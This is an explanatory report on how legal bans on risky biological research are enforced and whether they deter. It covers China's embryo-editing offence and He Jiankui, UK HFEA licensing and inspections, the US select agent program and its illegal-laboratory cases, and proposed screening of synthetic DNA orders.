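Legislators added an offence to Article 336 of the Criminal Law, which covers illegal medical practice. They adopted the change on 26 December 2020 and it took effect on 1 March 2021, according to NPC Observer's *Criminal Law Amendment (XI) of the People’s Republic of China*. If the circumstances are serious, it is now a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, or an edited or cloned animal embryo in a person. The maximum sentence is three years in prison in the basic case, according to Legal Era's *Stricter punishment for IP infringement in China*, and seven years in the most serious cases, according to China Daily's *China ups IPR protection, lowers criminal liability age in new law amendment*.

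The new offence made conviction more certain, because prosecutors no longer have to argue that an experiment was a form of medicine or that the scientist lacked a medical licence. It did not raise the maximum sentence, which was already ten years for illegal medical practice, according to legal academics cited by Scientific American. Evidence shows that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, so making conviction more certain was probably more useful than a longer sentence would have been, though it does not make discovery more likely.

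The offence does not cover gene therapy on patients or the editing of embryos that are never implanted. Nor does it cover a colleague who knows about an implantation and stays silent. The wording does not mention embryos made from edited eggs or sperm, so a court would have to decide whether they count as edited embryos. Implantation is a definite physical event, which makes it easier to prove than an intention, but He Jiankui's case showed that the doctor performing it may not know the embryo has been edited.

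In *人类胚胎基因犯罪刑法规制的检讨与探索*, Li objects to treating implantation as a kind of illegal medical practice. Li would create a separate crime of illegal experiments on human embryos, and punish only editing that has no medical purpose and seriously harms society. That would narrow the ban considerably and bring back arguments about purpose, such as He Jiankui's claim that he was protecting children from HIV.

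Ethical guidelines from July 2024 describe any clinical research on heritable editing as irresponsible and do not currently allow it, but Zou and colleagues find the guidelines more supportive of innovation in tone than earlier policies. More recent rules on new biomedical technologies give the health authorities control over research that implants manipulated embryos. According to Holod's *Китайский «доктор Франкенштейн» назвал лидера в области генной инженерии* (2026), these rules leave it unclear whether China might one day permit births from edited embryos.

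### Whether the punishment deterred others

Wei Wensheng, a gene-editing researcher at Peking University, called the sentences "definitely a deterrent to similar misconduct in China". By late 2026 nobody had confirmed the birth of another child from an edited embryo in any country, which is consistent with his view.

The lack of cases is weak evidence, however, because such experiments were already rare. The first paper showing how CRISPR could edit genes appeared in June 2012, and one known case followed in the next six and a half years. If that was the underlying rate and the punishment had no effect, the chance of eight years without another case would still be about 29%. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* reports that most scientists think it is too early to make babies from edited embryos, so they would presumably hold back even if it were legal. We can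 also count only disclosed births, and a scientist who learned from He's downfall might go ahead and tell nobody.

Others showed some interest in repeating the experiment. The Scientist reported that fertility clinics had sought He's advice. In Russia, the scientist Denis Rebrikov proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness, and argued that parents rather than scientists should decide. Zou and colleagues report that Rebrikov has not gone ahead because the Russian authorities have not approved it. The permit requirement therefore seems to have held him back more than the fear of prison, but such a requirement only restrains people who are willing to apply for a permit.

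He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and has returned to gene editing. In January 2026 he told the *New York Times* that he was working in a Beijing laboratory on ways to prevent Alzheimer's disease, so far only in mice. The authorities had confiscated his passport, according to Liberty Times' *滿血復活？* (2026). There is no public evidence that he has implanted an edited embryo since his release. The lifetime ban and the loss of his passport could explain that even if his views have not changed. He offered no apology and said that people had not been ready for his work. Holod reports that an unnamed sponsor was paying for his flat and a bodyguard, and that a state-funded medical academy in Shenzhen had offered him a job, so other scientists may conclude that a prison sentence need not end a career.

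Lu You, a cancer specialist who pioneered CRISPR treatment in patients, claimed more broadly that the sentences would warn anyone starting gene-editing trials about the consequences of breaking the rules. A recent case in Shanghai counts against this. In 2025 a six-year-old girl died after experimental gene therapy for a condition that did not threaten her life. The trial involved no embryos. Its lead researcher, Zilong Qiu, left her death out of his paper in *Nature*. The hospital paid a modest fine to a local health authority, but the public learned of the death only in July 2026, when *Science* and Retraction Watch, a site that reports on research misconduct, published an investigation. *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) reported that the medical school then opened an inquiry. Qiu has since lost his job, according to CBS News' *6-year-old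 girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing*. Unlike in the He case, at least one authority evidently knew before the journalists did but did not tell the public.

### Embryo-editing companies in the United States

American companies have begun working openly on the technology. Origin Genomics, in New York, tests gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos, and NPR describes Preventive, in San Francisco, as doing similar work. Origin's chief executive, Cathy Tie, previously co-founded Manhattan Genomics, which closed in March 2026 because of a conflict between its founders, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. Tie was personally involved with He Jiankui after his release, but says he has no part in Origin.

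American law bars these companies from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Doing so would require permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Congress has long forbidden the agency even to consider such experiments, however good the safety data. Laboratory research comes under a different rule, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, which Congress attaches to spending bills. It forbids the use of federal money to create or destroy human embryos for research, but it does not cover private money, so a company can edit embryos with its investors' funds in states that allow it. Britain's licensing regime would require the company to tell a national authority what it is doing, but neither American provision does.

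The companies say they want to change the law rather than break it. Tie hopes that Origin's data will persuade Congress to lift the ban on FDA review. But the rewards for breaking the law are growing. One couple donated three embryos to Origin and invested in it, hoping to avoid passing on an inherited condition that can lead to cancer. Before he co-founded Preventive, Lucas Harrington estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. The methods are also improving. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, June 2026) describes new laboratory editing of human embryos at the single-cell stage.

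### Secrecy and work abroad

Critics of bans argue that prohibition drives such work underground or to countries with weaker rules, where nobody checks that it is safe. He Jiankui's case partly supports the argument about secrecy. He could not have obtained honest approval for a forbidden experiment, so he used false papers, and no independent reviewer could stop his bad decisions. By his own account, one of the twins did not have the edit in both copies of the gene and so would not be protected from HIV. A competent review would probably have rejected the project, since doctors already had a reliable way to stop fathers with HIV from infecting their children.

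However, He Jiankui worked in secret before the tough law existed, when the only fixed penalty was a small fine for a clinic. Repealing the prison sentence would not bring people like him into the open unless the government also allowed edited embryos to be implanted. Companies and couples in the United States are already preparing for that, so legalisation would probably lead to many more edited pregnancies than the one known secret project did. Legalisation would be worthwhile only if supervision made each pregnancy much safer.

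There is better evidence for migration in a neighbouring field. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, announced the birth of a baby conceived with DNA from three people, using a procedure he had carried out in Mexico because the United States did not allow it. In August 2017 He Jiankui asked a business contact to find investors for "genetic medical tourism" in China or in Thailand, where the rules might be friendlier. A year later he and Zhang discussed opening a clinic in China. Alta Charo, a bioethicist and lawyer who advises government agencies and private companies, told NPR she fears that genome-editing tourism will come next.

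So far, though, the one confirmed violator worked secretly in his own country, and no embryo-editing company is known to have started a pregnancy abroad. This may be because the American companies can legally do a lot of research at home. They will have a stronger motive to leave once they believe their methods are ready for patients, and a country without a clear rule could then attract them.

In July 2026 Japan's parliament passed a law that punishes implanting an edited embryo with up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both. Basic research remains legal, but scientists must submit their plans to the government and wait 60 days before they start, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. Officials can order changes or stop the work. They will therefore have a record of the laboratories that declare embryo editing, and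 a laboratory that edits embryos without declaring it will be breaking the law before any pregnancy begins.

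## Licensed embryo research in the United Kingdom

Unlicensed research on human embryos has been a crime in Britain since August 1991, when the offences in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* took full effect. The Act bans a few kinds of work outright and allows other embryo research with a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which also regulates fertility clinics.

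### What no licence can permit

The best-known ban, the 14-day limit, forbids anyone to keep or use a human embryo after the primitive streak appears. The streak is a band of cells that forms as the embryo begins to lay out a body. Scientists could disagree about when it is visible, so the Act presumes that it has appeared by the end of 14 days, counted from the day the process of creating the embryo began and excluding any time in a freezer. An inspector can therefore check compliance against the dates in a laboratory's records, without judging what the scientist intended.

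A licence also cannot permit anyone to place a human embryo in an animal. The Act forbids placing an embryo in a woman if its DNA has been altered or if it was made from altered eggs or sperm. China's 2021 offence does not mention the second case. Regulations can make an exception for treatments that prevent serious mitochondrial disease, which mothers pass on through a small set of genes outside the cell nucleus.

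| Conduct | Can a licence permit it? | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping or using an embryo beyond the 14-day limit | No | 10 years |
| Placing a human embryo in an animal | No | 10 years |
| Placing a genetically altered embryo in a woman | No, apart from the mitochondrial exception | 10 years |
| Creating, keeping or using a human-animal embryo without a licence | Yes, within the 14-day limit | 10 years |
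| Creating, keeping or using a human embryo for research without a licence | Yes, within the 14-day limit | 2 years |
| Knowingly or recklessly giving false information to obtain a licence | No | 2 years |

Courts can also impose fines. Working without a licence usually carries the lighter sentence, although it is the offence that leaves the HFEA with no record of the laboratory. Parliament seems to have graded the offences by how objectionable the work is rather than by how hard it is to detect.

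In England and Wales, a prosecution under the Act requires the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. Staff charged with unlicensed work have a defence if they were following instructions from someone they reasonably believed had the necessary authority. A technician who discovers that the licence never existed therefore has less to fear from reporting it.

### One project from application to renewal

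In January 2016 four members of the HFEA's Licence Committee considered whether to renew project R0162 at the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London. Their papers, listed in the HFEA's *Licence Committee minutes* (2016), included an inspection report, a peer review and a reply to that review from the "person responsible", the named individual who must make sure that the project keeps to its licence. The committee agreed to the renewal, which let Kathy Niakan's team edit genes in embryos for research, using the same technique that He Jiankui would soon use in secret.

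Scientists start a new project with an enquiry form and a conversation with the regulator's staff, according to the HFEA's *Applying for a research licence*. They then need an independent ethics committee's approval and a "person responsible" who has completed a self-assessment on the law. The application fee is £500 to £750. Peer reviewers check whether the project falls within the Act, whether it needs human embryos, and whether it needs the number and types requested. The research must also serve one of eight aims, such as treating infertility or understanding miscarriage.

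If the reviews are satisfactory, inspectors visit the laboratory, meet the team and go through the protocols before the Licence Committee decides. The HFEA aims to process most complete applications within four months. It cannot issue a licence until the applicant and the person responsible have acknowledged the conditions in writing, so neither can easily claim later that they did not know them.

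The HFEA's *Standard Licence Conditions* (2022) confine the work to the premises named on the licence and require the centre to supply information within 28 days of a written request. Scientists must keep records in the form the HFEA specifies and may not delete anything from them for a set period. They may not use an embryo allocated to research for any other purpose. If the records are complete, an inspector can trace each embryo from the supplying clinic to disposal.

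A research licence lasts at most three years, after which the scientists have to apply for renewal. This gives the regulator a regular chance to end a project without proving that anyone broke the law.

### Inspection, entry and seizure

A schedule to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* requires all licensed premises to be inspected at least every two years. Inspectors may enter at any reasonable time, examine equipment, copy records and watch the work. They can seize anything they reasonably believe the HFEA may need for a decision about the licence. Obstructing an inspector is an offence punishable by a fine.

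These powers apply to licensed sites. To search any other building, the HFEA must persuade a magistrate that there are reasonable grounds to believe somebody has committed an offence there. A warrant then allows HFEA officers to enter with police, by force if necessary, and seize evidence. The HFEA can therefore investigate undeclared activity, but only after somebody has given it a reason to suspect a particular place.

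The two-year rule resembles the fixed schedule that solves the inspection game, in that the HFEA must keep visiting a laboratory even if its last few reports were clean. The drawback is that inspectors must spend time on sites that give no cause for concern. In response to an HFEA consultation on making inspections more flexible, the charity Progress Educational Trust (2023) warned that clinics that had criticised or sued the regulator might see extra visits as persecution, and it wanted the HFEA to show how it reached its decisions. It also complained that the consultation discussed inspection only for treatment centres, as if research were an afterthought.

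### The compliance record

In the year to March 2025, 19 establishments had licences for research, according to the HFEA's *The fertility sector 2024/25* (2025). Another 107 had licences to provide fertility treatment, and 15 had licences only to store eggs, sperm or embryos. The 19 are sites, and each may run more than one licensed project.

Inspectors made 88 visits that year and recorded 131 breaches, which the regulator calls non-compliances. It graded six as critical and 63 as major. A clinic might commit a major breach, for example, by storing embryos after the patients' consent had expired. The 131 breaches exclude any at research-only sites, so the total does not measure how well those laboratories comply. Anyone who wanted a figure for research would have to start with the inspection reports that the regulator publishes on individual centres.

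Centres or their staff may also report breaches. In 2025–26 the HFEA dealt with 961 reported incidents and investigated 13 clinical whistleblowing allegations, some of which turned out to be outside its remit, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026). Inspectors leave leaflets in clinics explaining how to raise a concern, and the law protects employees who do.

The HFEA's only regulatory sanctions are to suspend, restrict, revoke or refuse to issue a licence. If it has reasonable grounds to suspect that revocation would be justified, it can suspend a licence immediately for up to three months and then extend the suspension. Revocation takes longer, because the licence holder has 28 days to ask to argue against it and can later demand a reconsideration. Suspension stops all work under the licence and requires much less proof than a conviction, so some penalty becomes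 quicker and more certain.

Annual inspection figures cannot show whether prosecutors have ever charged anyone over embryo research. The regulator's strongest power is to search premises under a warrant, but in answer to a request about its powers of entry, it stated that it had neither applied for nor carried out a search warrant in the previous three years (HFEA, 2012). It may have had no reason to suspect anyone, or it may not have been looking beyond the sites it licensed.

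### How to read a low count of violations

Suppose four of the 19 research sites have kept embryos beyond the limit, and inspectors visit all 19. If the inspectors have a 90% chance of noticing the violation at each of the four sites, the probability that they find none is one in 10,000. If they have a 10% chance, it is 66%. A clean record is therefore good evidence of compliance only if we have some idea of how often inspectors would notice a violation.

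Inspectors are unlikely to see a violation directly. If a laboratory kept an embryo for a week past the legal limit, a single visit at a random time in a two-year period would have about a 1% chance of falling in that week. Inspectors therefore depend on records, which the violator writes, and on colleagues who are willing to talk.

Breaches of the 14-day limit may also have been rare because, for the first 25 years of the regime, laboratories could not keep human embryos alive anywhere near that long. Researchers first reported reaching about 13 days in 2016. Earlier compliance provides very little evidence about deterrence, since few scientists could have broken the rule.

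The HFEA's counts of breaches and incidents at clinics can mislead. Recorded breaches fell by 42% in 2024/25, but the HFEA attributed much of the fall to fewer inspections. Reported incidents rose by 36% in the same year, possibly because clinics reported them more diligently. Forty-two clinics reported no incidents, but the HFEA cautioned that this did not automatically mean they were safer.

Checks that do not rely on the laboratory's own account would provide better evidence. Inspectors could compare the number of embryos that clinics recorded sending to a laboratory with the number the laboratory recorded receiving, using and discarding. If the totals repeatedly matched, compliance would be the more likely explanation for a low count of breaches. The HFEA could also choose some sites at random for unannounced visits and see whether inspectors found more breaches than on announced visits.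 It listed five unannounced inspections in 2024/25, but these were "focused" visits, and sites chosen because of a concern are not representative of the rest.

Two independent checks would allow a rough estimate of how many breaches both had missed. Suppose inspectors find 12 breaches and a separate audit of the same sites finds ten, six of which the inspectors had also found. The inspectors have caught 60% of the breaches found by the audit. If they caught the same share of all breaches, there were about 20 in total, and the two checks together missed about four. The estimate will be too low if both checks rely on the same false records. With only 19 research sites, the HFEA would also need several years of results to make a useful estimate.

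How serious breaches come to light is also informative. If whistleblowers or journalists exposed them at laboratories that had recently passed inspection, weak detection would better explain a low count.

### Few laboratories and scarce embryos

Embryo research should still be among the easier kinds of research to police, because nineteen sites are few enough for inspectors to know each one. The HFEA gives each inspector a portfolio of centres, partly so that they get to know the centres and build a working relationship with them. Familiarity could also make an inspector too trusting, which is one reason a separate committee makes the licensing decisions.

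Embryos are also scarce. Donors must consent to their use, and the Act forbids paying for them unless the HFEA has authorised it. Most importantly, a licensed clinic may not supply stored embryos for research to anyone without a licence. A clinic that did so would risk its whole business for someone else's experiment, so clinics have a strong reason to check who is asking. American laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens do not depend on a supplier in the same way, since a microbe can be grown from a small sample.

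The regime is weaker outside the licensed sector. Apricity was an unlicensed "virtual clinic" that arranged fertility treatment online. When it closed in December 2024, some patients reported losing thousands of pounds. The HFEA could not take enforcement action because the company's services fell outside the Act. Apricity was not doing embryo research, but the case shows how little a licensing authority can do about an activity that does not require a licence.

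### Proposals to extend the 14-day limit

In 2024 the HFEA proposed extending the limit to 28 days so that scientists could study a stage at which some miscarriages and birth defects begin. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue* asked members of the public to consider different approaches as part of the council's review of the limit. The limit is written into the Act, so changing it would require legislation. The HFEA reported that legislative reform made no progress in 2025–26.

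A 28-day limit would be no harder to verify than the present 14-day limit, because inspectors would still be comparing dates. It would also remove the motive for some violations by making research between days 14 and 28 lawful. Opponents can reply that once Parliament has changed the limit, it could do so again, and that scientists might expect a further extension when their methods improve.

Mondaq's *House Of Lords Debate On Fertility Treatment Regulation* (2026) reports that speakers in a Lords debate on fertility law on 4 June 2026 discussed ending the requirement for donors to consent to each named research project. Broader consent would help laboratories obtain embryos that patients are willing to give. But inspectors can compare a consent form that names a project with the actual use of the embryo. Without such forms, the HFEA would need another record for this check.

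### Embryo models and the legal definition

Scientists can now use stem cells to make structures that imitate an early embryo without an egg or sperm. Whether the Act covers these embryo models is uncertain. It circularly defines an embryo as "a live human embryo" and includes an egg undergoing any process capable of resulting in one, but a model does not begin as an egg. If a model is not legally an embryo, the scientist needs no licence and the 14-day limit does not apply. The most direct way to find out whether a model could develop like an embryo would be to place it in a womb, which no responsible authority would allow.

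A similar problem arose in 2001, when a court ruled that the Act did not cover embryos made by cell nuclear replacement, the cloning technique that produced Dolly the sheep. The Act's definition of an embryo had been written before the technique existed. The ruling meant that nobody needed a licence for reproductive cloning, so the HFEA could not block it by refusing one. Parliament quickly made it a crime to place an embryo made this way in a woman, with a maximum sentence of ten years. Higher courts later reversed the ruling.

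The Act now lets the health secretary widen the definition of an embryo by regulations when developments in science make that necessary or desirable. Using this power for embryo models would bring them under the licensing regime without a new Act. The 14-day count would suit them badly, because it starts when the process of creating the embryo begins, and a model can resemble a two-week embryo in much less time. The ban on continuing after the primitive streak appears would suit them better, but inspectors would then have to examine the structure instead of checking a date.

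Stem-cell models of embryos would also be harder to police than embryos. Stem cells multiply in the laboratory, so scientists do not need a new donation for each experiment, and no fertility clinic has to risk its licence to supply the cells. In 2024 a group led from Cambridge published a voluntary code under which a committee reviews proposed work on models. Scientists who want to publish or win grants have some reason to follow the code, but it gives nobody the right to enter a laboratory that ignores it.

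## Registered and unregistered pathogen laboratories in the United States

American law allows research on anthrax, plague and Ebola virus only at sites registered with the government. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly manage the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants.

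Congress ordered the present system in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in autumn 2001, killing five people. The FBI later concluded that the sender was an Army laboratory scientist whose job involved working with anthrax, but he died before prosecutors could charge him. The system therefore has to guard against authorised staff as well as outsiders.

### What a registered laboratory must do

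An organisation that wants to hold a listed agent must tell the program which agents it wants, where it will keep them, what work it plans and who will have access. Inspectors visit the site before the program issues a certificate, and the organisation must typically renew its registration every three years.

The FBI checks each person's records for legal bars to access, such as a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, or unlawful presence in the United States. In 2024 it identified 18 people with such a bar, while the program granted 4,210 approvals. The check can exclude people with a relevant record, but it is little help in judging the intentions of a scientist without one.

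Registered laboratories keep inventories of their agents and need permission before transferring any. They must also get separate approval for a few "restricted experiments", such as making a listed agent resistant to a drug in a way that could make the disease harder to control. This approval requirement is the part of the program that most resembles a research ban. The program received two requests for such experiments in 2024 and approved both.

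Inspections can be announced or unannounced. Laboratories must immediately report any theft, loss or release. A "release" includes an escape from the containment area, or a needlestick or animal bite that exposes even one worker.

If a laboratory breaks the rules, the program can suspend or revoke its registration, or refer it to investigators who can seek civil fines. The statute capped these fines at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, before adjustments for inflation. Knowingly possessing a listed agent without registration is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

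### Inspections and incidents in 2024

The program's latest annual report gives these figures for 2024:

| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations at the end of the year | 230 |
| People approved for access | 8,902 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported releases | 273 |
| Security matters passed to the FBI | 14 |
| Organisations referred for possible fines | 1 |
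| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

None of the 273 reported releases made anyone ill. Eight of the nine losses resulted from poor record-keeping, and the laboratory recovered the material in the ninth. Unregistered organisations reported 190 of the releases. These organisations include hospital and diagnostic laboratories, whose staff may handle a patient's sample before anyone knows that it contains a listed agent. Once the laboratory identifies the agent, it must register, destroy the sample or transfer it to a registered site.

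The program infers from the small number of compliance problems that most registered organisations follow the rules. As with British embryo laboratories, the strength of that inference depends on how many problems inspectors would notice. The one referral for a possible fine concerned inventories and records, which are comparatively easy to check. Inspectors would find it harder to spot an unapproved experiment by approved staff in an approved room. Colleagues might notice it, but the confidential reporting systems received one report in 2024 and no more than five in any year since 2015.

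Laboratories are rarely fined. Gregory Demske of the health department's inspector general's office testified that his office had received 68 referrals from the CDC since the 2002 law and found violations in 30 of them. The fines came to about $2.4 million, and no federal agency had paid one, according to the encyclopedia article *Select Agent Program*. For most laboratories, an order to stop work is probably a bigger threat than a fine.

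### Texas A&M's unreported infections

In February 2006 a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a disease caused by a listed bacterium. Blood tests on three other workers that year showed signs of exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The university should have reported these incidents immediately, but it told the CDC about the brucellosis case only in April 2007. By then the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, had requested the university's safety records under Texas's public information law.

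The CDC suspended all the university's work on select agents in June 2007. Its inspectors then found further violations, including people who had access to select agents without approval. In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million, then the largest fine in the program's history.

The Sunshine Project succeeded by comparing Texas A&M's internal records with what the university had told the government. It could obtain those records because Texas A&M is a public university. A private company could have refused to release them.

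The fine gave other universities a reason to report accidents, but the strength of that reason depends on their chance of being caught. Suppose a university that hides an infection has a 10% chance of being caught, which would cost it $1 million. The expected cost of hiding the infection is then $100,000. A university that cared only about money would hide it if it expected reporting to cost more than that, for example because the CDC might suspend its research. Heavy penalties for accidents themselves can therefore make the reporting rule harder to enforce.

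### The prosecution of Thomas Butler

In January 2003, a few weeks before the current regulations took effect, Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, told the university that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. Dozens of FBI agents went to Lubbock to investigate. Butler signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but later withdrew it and said the agents had pressed him into signing.

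Prosecutors eventually brought 69 charges. In December 2003 the jury acquitted Butler of 22, including the charge of lying to the FBI about the vials and most of the others involving plague. It convicted him of 47. Three concerned a package of plague bacteria that he sent to Tanzania without the required export licence. The other 44 concerned money, mainly clinical-trial payments that the university said he should have passed on to it. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2005.

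Many scientists thought the case would discourage lawful research. While Butler was awaiting trial, the presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine wrote to the attorney general that it might deter other scientists from working on defences against bioterrorism. Butler went to prison for fraud and an illegal shipment, not for reporting a loss. But the investigation began with his report, and other researchers may have concluded that reporting a missing vial would lead the FBI to examine everything else they had done.

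It is hard to tell how much work the case discouraged. The number of registered organisations has mostly declined since 2015, and 105 withdrew between 2015 and 2024, but the three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. Slow approvals may also deter applicants. One of the seven new registrations the program approved in 2024 came from an application submitted in 2019.

### The warehouse in Reedley

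In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a bad smell and a garden hose coming out of a warehouse that was supposed to be vacant. Inside she found about 1,000 mice, vials with labels such as "HIV" and "Malaria", and workers filling pregnancy test kits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *She uncovered a terrifying lab hidden in California* (2026). One refrigerator was labeled "Ebola".

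The operator, Jia Bei Zhu, had run the business in Fresno. In 2022 a customer sued his company, and a court ordered an inspection of its premises. KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty* reports that the inspectors found refrigerators holding pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers. The lawsuit thus exposed part of the operation before Harper found the warehouse, but the company then moved to Reedley, changed its name and kept the laboratory running.

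The CDC determined that at least 20 potentially infectious agents were present. But nobody tested the vials, and labels do not prove what a vial contains. Most of the diseases in the published accounts, including HIV, malaria, dengue and hepatitis, are caused by pathogens that are not on the select agent list. Ebola virus is on the list, so confirming that it was in the refrigerator would have mattered a great deal to any prosecution for unregistered possession.

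Prosecutors instead charged Zhu over the COVID-19 tests his company sold. The company had imported faulty tests from China and told customers they were American-made and authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In May 2026 a jury convicted him of one count of conspiracy, eight of wire fraud, two of distributing adulterated and misbranded medical devices, and one of making a false statement to the FDA. He faces up to 31 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reedley biolab operator convicted in scheme to sell millions of faulty COVID* (2026).

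The case was still open in November 2026. The court had postponed sentencing in August, according to ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026), and again in October after Zhu's lawyers asked for a new trial. KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) listed the motion for 16 November and sentencing for 14 December. On 9 November, state health officials began removing the remaining materials, including test kits, from the warehouse for destruction, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026).

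Prosecutors did not charge Zhu with running an illegal laboratory, and his lawyer has denied that he ran one. As in the case of He Jiankui, who was convicted of practising medicine without a licence, prosecutors used an offence that they could prove. Zhu's long potential sentence may deter people from selling fake medical products, but the owner of an unregistered laboratory can learn little from it about the penalty for running one.

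### The garage in Las Vegas

On 9 January 2026 a house cleaner told the FBI about a suspected laboratory in the garage of a Las Vegas rental house. She had noticed a foul "hospital" smell when somebody left the door unlocked. She and another worker said they had become severely ill in April 2025, about five days after entering the garage, according to KTNV's *Police source describes falling 'deathly ill' after entering garage*. Police identified Zhu as the owner of the house, which property records listed under a company linked to one of his aliases.

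Officers searched the house on 31 January. Most of what they took was consistent with components of diagnostic test kits, and the FBI also identified older influenza samples. According to KTNV's *Inside the Las Vegas biolab*, genetic sequencing showed that the influenza viruses were not new or engineered, and the FBI saw no sign of an ongoing threat to public health. Investigators did not establish why the material was there, though they speculated that it came from Reedley or from an abandoned plan to open a medical laboratory in Las Vegas. The tests do not support early fears of a secret weapons laboratory or show that the material caused the workers' illness.

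Federal prosecutors charged the property manager with illegally possessing guns found at his own home. They later dropped the charges but can refile them. He still faced a Nevada charge of improperly disposing of hazardous waste when KTNV's *Federal charges for property manager connected to Las Vegas illegal biolab dropped* appeared.

Even a thorough investigation of one site may not reveal another. The most worrying part of the Las Vegas case is how long the garage went unnoticed. Federal prosecutors had charged Zhu in October 2023, and Congress had investigated his Reedley laboratory. If the cleaner's account is right, the material was in a house he owned for at least nine months before anyone told the FBI.

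### Finding laboratories that never registered

The select agent program has no list of unregistered laboratories to inspect. If one were hidden among 100,000 commercial buildings, inspectors making 196 visits a year to buildings chosen at random would have about a 0.2% chance of reaching it each year. They need someone to direct them to the right building. In Reedley that person was a local official, and in Las Vegas it was a cleaner. Neither had a role in the program.

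Unregistered possession is not always part of a covert project. When the CDC proposed stricter reporting rules, it noted that select agents had been discovered at least 100 times since 2003 at facilities not registered to hold them. Some of these facilities were well known. In 2014 government scientists found vials of smallpox virus that had apparently been forgotten for decades in a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus. A rule that encourages institutions to search their own freezers could help uncover such material, especially if those who report it promptly do not expect prosecution.

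Training people who already enter buildings, such as fire inspectors and code enforcement officers, and giving them a number to call would probably help more to detect deliberately concealed laboratories. Some of their reports would be false alarms, because a lawful diagnostic company may also have refrigerators, mice and alarming labels. But a first visit by someone who can tell a test kit from a bacterial culture costs far less than a search by officers in protective suits.

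A private laboratory can hold many dangerous organisms without registering if they are not on the select agent list, and even perfect inspections would not close this gap. The ordinary virus that causes COVID-19, for example, was not on the 2024 list, although certain hybrids of it with the original SARS virus were. The risk-based funding policy of 2026 does not close the gap either, because its prohibitions apply only to federally funded work.

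A list can also fail because the law that enforces it is poorly drafted. In 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge of possessing ricin without registration because the criminal statute's cross-reference to the regulations did not cover ricin, even though ricin had been on the regulators' list for years. Congress corrected the mistake in 2019.

The House committee that investigated Reedley concluded that unlicensed and unknown laboratories pose a "profound threat" to the country. Untested vials are weak evidence for such a strong claim, and there is no public evidence of an engineered pathogen at either site. The committee's findings about the regulations are better supported, because a laboratory that avoids listed agents and federal funding can escape both of the main federal checks on dangerous biological research.

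### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Some of these laboratories might still have to buy synthetic DNA from a company that can check them. Scientists routinely order it by sending a company the sequence they want, and use it to develop tests, vaccines and medicines. It can also help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin, so the companies can act as a check on inputs, much as licensed clinics do when they supply embryos to British researchers.

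To screen properly, a company checks both the order and the customer. Software compares the requested DNA with known "sequences of concern", which contribute to the danger of a pathogen or toxin. A specialist then judges whether any match is meaningful, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. The company also verifies who the customer is, whether they belong to a real institution, and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. If it still has doubts, it can refuse the order and contact the authorities.

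Screening also produces false alarms, but a company can resolve many of them by questioning the customer. A vaccine researcher, for example, can supply a project description and the name of a biosafety officer. A match is therefore more useful than an anonymous pattern of purchases, provided that the company contacts the institution and does not accept a letterhead as proof.

American companies do not have to screen orders, according to ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a briefing from an advocacy group that wants to make screening compulsory. The government has published voluntary guidance since 2010, and many large companies follow it. A 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen, but a May 2025 executive order directed officials to revise or replace it. In tests, many companies have filled orders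 that careful screening should have stopped.

Voluntary screening puts careful companies at a disadvantage, since they pay for specialists and sometimes turn away customers. The chief executive of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA manufacturer, told ARI's readers that the vast majority of companies, but not all, are good actors. A malicious buyer needs only one company that does not screen orders, so the least careful seller matters more than the industry average.

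### What S. 3741 would change

On 29 January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). According to *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026), it would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require DNA manufacturers to screen orders and customers. The government would keep a list of sequences of concern, and companies would have to verify customers' identities and submit to audits.

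The bill would allow civil penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. If a company saves $100,000 by not screening and would face the maximum penalty if caught, the formula for deterrence implies that the chance of punishment must be above about 12% to make not screening unprofitable on average. If the company saves $1 million, the chance must be above 57%. Regular audits would therefore be very important for large companies.

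Losing customers may worry companies more than the fine. Recipients of federal funds would have to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that comply, according to BillTrack50. Universities are major buyers, so a company that failed its assessment could lose much of its business without any court case. The rule would also give foreign companies that want to sell to American universities a reason to screen.

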